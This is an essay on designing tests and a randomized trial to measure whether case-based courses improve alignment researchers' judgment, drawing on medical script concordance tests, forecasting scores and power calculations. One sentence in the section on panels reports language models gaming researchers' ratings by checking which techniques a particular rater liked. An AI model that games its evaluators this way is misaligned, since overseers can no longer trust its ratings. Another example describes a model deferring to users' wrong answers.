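To find out whether the cases improved learners' judgment, a teacher needs to test how they make decisions with incomplete information and compare them with similar people who spent the same hours differently. Learners' enthusiasm isn't enough to show this, because problem-based learning raised medical students' satisfaction more than any other outcome. Medicine and engineering education have tests of such decisions, but learners can raise their scores on all of them without making better choices in their own research.

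### Giving credit when experts disagree

The script concordance test measures how doctors interpret new information. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 63-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department with weakness on her left side. A student who is considering a brain abscess learns that she had dental work a month ago, then rates how this changes the hypothesis on a scale from −2 (ruled out or almost ruled out) through 0 (no change) to +2 (certain or almost certain).

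An alignment version might concern a model that agrees with users' wrong answers. The learner suspects that the model defers to users, then finds out that it also got most of the same questions wrong when no user had offered an opinion. Suppose ten experts have answered, with six choosing −1, three choosing −2 and one choosing 0. A learner's score is the number of experts who chose the same answer, divided by the number who chose the most popular one. So −1 scores 6/6 = 1, −2 scores 3/6 = 0.5, 0 scores 1/6 ≈ 0.17, and +1 and +2 score nothing.

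This scoring suits hard cases because it can use questions on which experts disagree. TASTE's filters removed most such questions. Scores also rise with training, at least over long periods. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reports average scores of 52 for medical students, 71 for doctors in specialist training and 77 for specialists. But in *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, a 40-question test did not clearly separate senior students from junior doctors training in general practice. A short course would probably produce a smaller difference than the one between those two groups.

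Students who get credit on a script concordance test usually seem to deserve it. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, had 209 students write down their reasoning, and over 99% of the answers that earned credit came with reasons like the experts'. The test still assumes that agreeing with the experts means using the information well, as Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) state in *Script Concordance Tests*. That assumption is safer when the experts are radiation oncologists than when they are alignment researchers.

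Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, argued that the scoring makes the answer key logically inconsistent. For instance, if five experts answer +1 and five answer −1, both answers earn full marks, while a learner who thinks the evidence points in both directions and answers 0 gets nothing. They also found that studies of the test's reliability had generally ignored how much scores would change with another panel or on another day.

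Their third objection was that extreme answers earn less credit on average, so people can raise their scores by avoiding them. They reanalysed an earlier test and found that someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the people who took it. They concluded that nobody should recommend this way of scoring.

Lubarsky, Gagnon and Charlin (2013) replied that scoring was "not a black and white issue", and Lineberry and colleagues (2014) answered that strong inferences about examinees require stronger evidence. In the 2018 study, which supplied some of that evidence, Lubarsky and colleagues noted that the reanalysed test had a panel of only eight, when high-stakes tests need at least 15. They tried the same strategy, answering 0 throughout, on three tests with panels of 16 to 42. It would have scored 52 or 53 on each, well below the averages of 59 to 68. In radiation oncology,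 though, it would have scored as well as the medical students who answered honestly.

Test writers can weaken the trick by dropping questions to which most experts answered 0. In radiation oncology, cutting these from 24% of the test to under 7% lowered the trick's score to more than two standard deviations below average. But the test then rarely measures whether someone can recognize irrelevant information, which researchers need to do, for example, to see that a reversal in one of twelve subject areas may mean nothing. An alignment test should probably keep these questions and check whether trained learners have just started giving more cautious answers.

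Language models have recently taken, written and scored the test. For *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, McCoy and colleagues collected 750 questions. The published version tested ten models from 2024 and 2025, according to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* The best, OpenAI's o3, scored 67.8%. Models matched or beat students on several exams but did not match senior doctors. They also chose extreme answers too often. If Lineberry and colleagues are right about extreme answers, some of the shortfall may come from how the models used the scale rather than how well they understood the patients.

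Hudon, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners Using AI-Generated Script Concordance Tests*, had ChatGPT write 32 questions and used language models as the panel. The panel had six members but only three models, each used with and without the course notes. They conclude that models given course material can reliably simulate expert reasoning, but they compared the models' answers with those of 25 second-year students, not with experts'. All 25 students got full marks on four of the questions, so those were not hard. A teacher could use models to draft questions like these, but would still need people for the panel.

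Even with a good panel, learners may pick up its preferences. When Baig and colleagues showed language models examples of researchers' ratings, the models often resorted to checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. People who have read one panel's reasons in fifty cases could do the same. The test therefore needs a second panel that had no part in the course, preferably from other research groups. If learners agree more with the course's panel after the course but not with the new one, they have learned to imitate the course's panel.

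### Forecasting results

Forecasts can be scored without the panel because an experiment supplies the answer. With the Brier score, where lower is better, learners get the best average score by reporting what they believe. A learner who correctly believes that a safety fix has a 70% chance of working on a second model, and reports 70%, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming 90% to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.25, the same as always answering 50%.

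A score is hard to interpret unless we know how often the predicted events happen. Suppose that two of ten fixes work. A learner who can't tell which ones will work but knows that most fixes fail could say 20% every time and score 0.16. Another learner gives 60% to the two that work and to two that fail, and 10% to the other six. That learner scores (2 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.11. The improvement from 0.16 to 0.11 reflects some knowledge of the individual fixes.

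The Brier score can also improve a lot when learners just become less confident. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) points out that a model with 80% accuracy on yes-or-no ratings gets a lower squared error by answering 0.17 and 0.83 than by answering 0 and 1. Suppose a learner picks the right outcome 60% of the time but always claims to be 90% sure. Their average score is 0.33. If a course teaches them to claim 60%, the score falls to 0.24, even though they are no better at picking outcomes. If they then learn to pick the right outcome 65% of the time, and claim to be 65% sure, it falls only to about 0.23.

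A course may be worth taking just because it teaches learners how far to trust their own predictions. But a trial should report that skill separately from how often learners rate the actual outcome as most likely. Otherwise a single lecture on overconfidence could look like a large gain in research judgment.

Learners may also remember the result they are asked to forecast. Someone who has read about emergent misalignment will forecast the secure-code control correctly from memory. Asking people whether they recognize a study helps, but they may know the finding without remembering where they saw it. A safer test uses experiments whose results are still unpublished when the test is given. Research groups would have to share those results privately, or the teacher could collect forecasts first and score them when the experiments finish.

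### Making people find the decision themselves

Script concordance questions give the learner the hypothesis to consider and the finding that matters, and forecasting questions give them the experiment. In a real project, researchers have to come up with these themselves, so someone who is very good at choosing between two controls on a test could still never think of running either.

For *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering* (2020), Argenta Price, the physicist Carl Wieman and colleagues interviewed more than 50 scientists, engineers and doctors about a problem each had solved at work. They found 29 decisions that came up in every field, and the average interview included 85% of them. These include deciding which problems matter, how to narrow one down, what information to collect, how far to believe it, whether an anomaly is important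 and whether the approach is working.

The list looks much like Neel Nanda's broad idea of research taste, but it does not show that taste is one general skill. The experts faced the same decisions but made them in very different ways, using detailed knowledge of their own subjects. In a chapter for the OECD, Wieman and Price therefore doubt that anyone can measure these decisions outside a particular subject. The test for an alignment course needs to use alignment problems, and perhaps to score people who study models' internals separately from people who design evaluations.

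Their tests take 30 to 60 minutes and start with a realistic problem that includes irrelevant details and leaves out information the student needs. The questions go from broad to narrow, and students can't change earlier answers. In an alignment version, a colleague might propose measuring deference by counting how often a model agrees with mistaken users. The learner says what to change. On the next screen, the learner answers whether it matters if the model knows the right answers, and the screen after that shows the data. A learner who raised the point unprompted gets more credit than one who saw it only when asked, and both get more than someone who still can't explain why it matters.

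Wieman and Price show how easily a test can make these decisions for students. One question in PISA, the international school test, asks when it is dangerous to run in hot weather, but specifies which variable to study and how much data to collect. By their count, the question makes seven of the decisions for the student. Multiple-choice research cases would also make such decisions for the student.

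*Assessing problem-solving in science and engineering programs* (Burkholder, Price and colleagues, 2019) found a wide range of skill in a pilot with chemical engineering students. The students' mental models of how the parts of a system affect each other were weaker than experts', which limited their ability to make predictions. The test picked up a difference one would expect, which is encouraging. But somebody has to read every answer, and Wieman and Price consider a question unsuitable if experts answer it inconsistently. Their method can therefore test whether learners notice a missing control, but it can't score a choice between two research agendas when experts disagree about which is better.

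### A ready-made bank of arguments

Cooper and colleagues offer a possible source of test items for questions that no experiment can settle. They collected short arguments about AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other subjects, and rated 951 critiques of them. Each rating covers, among other things, whether the critique attacks a central part of the argument, how strong the attack is and whether the critique's claims are true. The idea is that people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree about whether an objection to it is good.

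In one example, a writer claims to derive a moral conclusion from two purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The three raters scored this critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what somebody believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique, which the raters scored at least 0.95, objects that calling all her beliefs true already assumes a moral claim. A learner has to understand the argument to pick the better critique.

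To check their ratings, four of the raters independently scored the same 52 critiques, and two others scored some of them. They then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours, after which only three large ones remained. This is much better than the TASTE researchers managed, but an outside group might not share the consensus, since all the raters joined the discussion. The ratings made before any discussion are more reassuring. On 209 critiques, Oesterheld's differed from Cooper's by about 0.14 on average under the team's weighted measure, while those of the best model, GPT-5, differed by 0.21.

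The bank has 856 usable pairs of critiques of the same argument, far more than a trial needs, but Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, so the answer key is largely one person's opinion. Learners could also score well by noticing style, because the team's own long critiques are almost always strong and model-written critiques are disproportionately weak. A test writer should therefore choose pairs of similar length and origin. Even then, a higher score would show only that learners had become better at judging objections, not at choosing projects.

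### A trial

Suppose the course has thirty 40-minute cases, or 20 hours in all. Everyone first takes a short test, and a random draw then decides who gets the cases. The comparison group spends 20 hours reading and discussing the papers behind the cases. If the case group does better, the likely reason is that they had to commit to choices and got feedback, since both groups studied the same research.

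Comparing cases with mentoring would answer a different question, whether a programme could use cases to save mentors' time. Giving 54 people twenty hours of individual mentoring each would also take 1,080 hours, more than half a year of full-time work for one person. A programme could manage that only if it was going to provide the mentoring anyway.

The final test should use new cases by writers who had no part in the course, in mixed order and without headings such as "Controls". Learners should take it under supervision. The test needs two versions, so that half the learners can start with each and everyone can take the other six months later. The delay matters because medical students in problem-based courses seemed to learn less at first but forget less, while the emergency doctors' gains from their video game faded.

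The organizers should also choose one main measure in advance, because testing five independent measures would raise the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 23%. A sensible choice would be accuracy on two-choice questions that later experiments have settled, such as which of two controls removed an effect.

None of this shows whether learners have better ideas of their own. Six months after the course, each could submit five short research ideas and privately mark the one they would pursue. Outside researchers would then rate all five, without knowing who had taken the course or which idea the learner preferred. The average rating would measure the quality of the ideas, and the gap between the favourite's rating and those of the other four would measure how well the learner chooses among them, which Kanke's language models seemed unable to do.

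With 108 learners, that makes 540 ideas. If four raters each spent three minutes on every idea, the rating would take 108 hours in total. If one rater's scores have a reliability of about 0.2, as the Norwegian grant reviewers' did, the average of four has a reliability of 0.5. That much noise multiplies the measured effect by √0.5, so a true effect of 0.76 would look like 0.54. The ratings would also reflect the raters' shared prejudices, but they are still worth having because they concern the learners' own research and require learners to think of the options themselves.

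### How many people would it take?

If each person answers 40 two-choice questions and average accuracy is near 60%, luck alone gives each person's score a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 40 = 0.006. If true ability varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, that adds 0.05² = 0.0025. The total variance is 0.0085, a standard deviation of 9.2 points.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

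*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0085 / 0.05² ≈ 54 people.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A 5-point gain here equals one standard deviation of true ability, which would put the average learner above about 84% of untrained people. Few courses achieve that, so a cautious organizer would plan for a smaller gain.

| Change to the plan | People per group |
|---|---|
| None | 54 |
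| Adjust for a 40-question test taken before the course | 49 |
| Use 80 questions instead of 40 | 35 |
| One learner in five misses the final test | 68 |
| The true gain is 2.5 points | 214 |
| The gain varies between questions by 5 points (standard deviation) | 67 |
| The gain varies between questions by 10 points | about 250 |

The last two rows matter if the organizers want to draw conclusions about cases other than the 40 they used. A course might help a lot with missing controls and not at all with results due to chance, so the average gain would depend on which questions were on the test. Adding learners can't remove that uncertainty. If the gain varies between questions by more than about 11 points, the test needs more questions, however many people take it. Asking four questions about each of ten cases would not fully solve this, because a learner who misunderstands a case may get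 all four wrong.

A trial with two groups of 54 needs 108 people. MATS had about 120 fellows in summer 2026, so nearly all of them would have to take part and finish. Fellows who share an office would also talk about the cases, which would make the two groups more alike. ARENA's course in May and June had 26 participants. With 13 in each group, a trial would have only about a 28% chance of detecting a 5-point gain, and the true gain would have to be about 10 points for that chance to reach 80%. ARENA would have to combine results from five courses of that size to reach 108 people. BlueDot has trained more than enough people, but many are beginners, who might respond to cases differently from full-time researchers.

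The assumption that true ability varies by 5 points is a guess, but organizers can easily check it before building a course. If it is right, people's scores on two 40-question tests should correlate at about 0.29. MATS gave a research-taste test to 393 applicants in one round, and a programme of that size could estimate the correlation fairly well by giving its applicants both tests. A correlation near zero would mean scores depend mostly on luck, and the organizers would need better questions before recruiting anyone for a trial.
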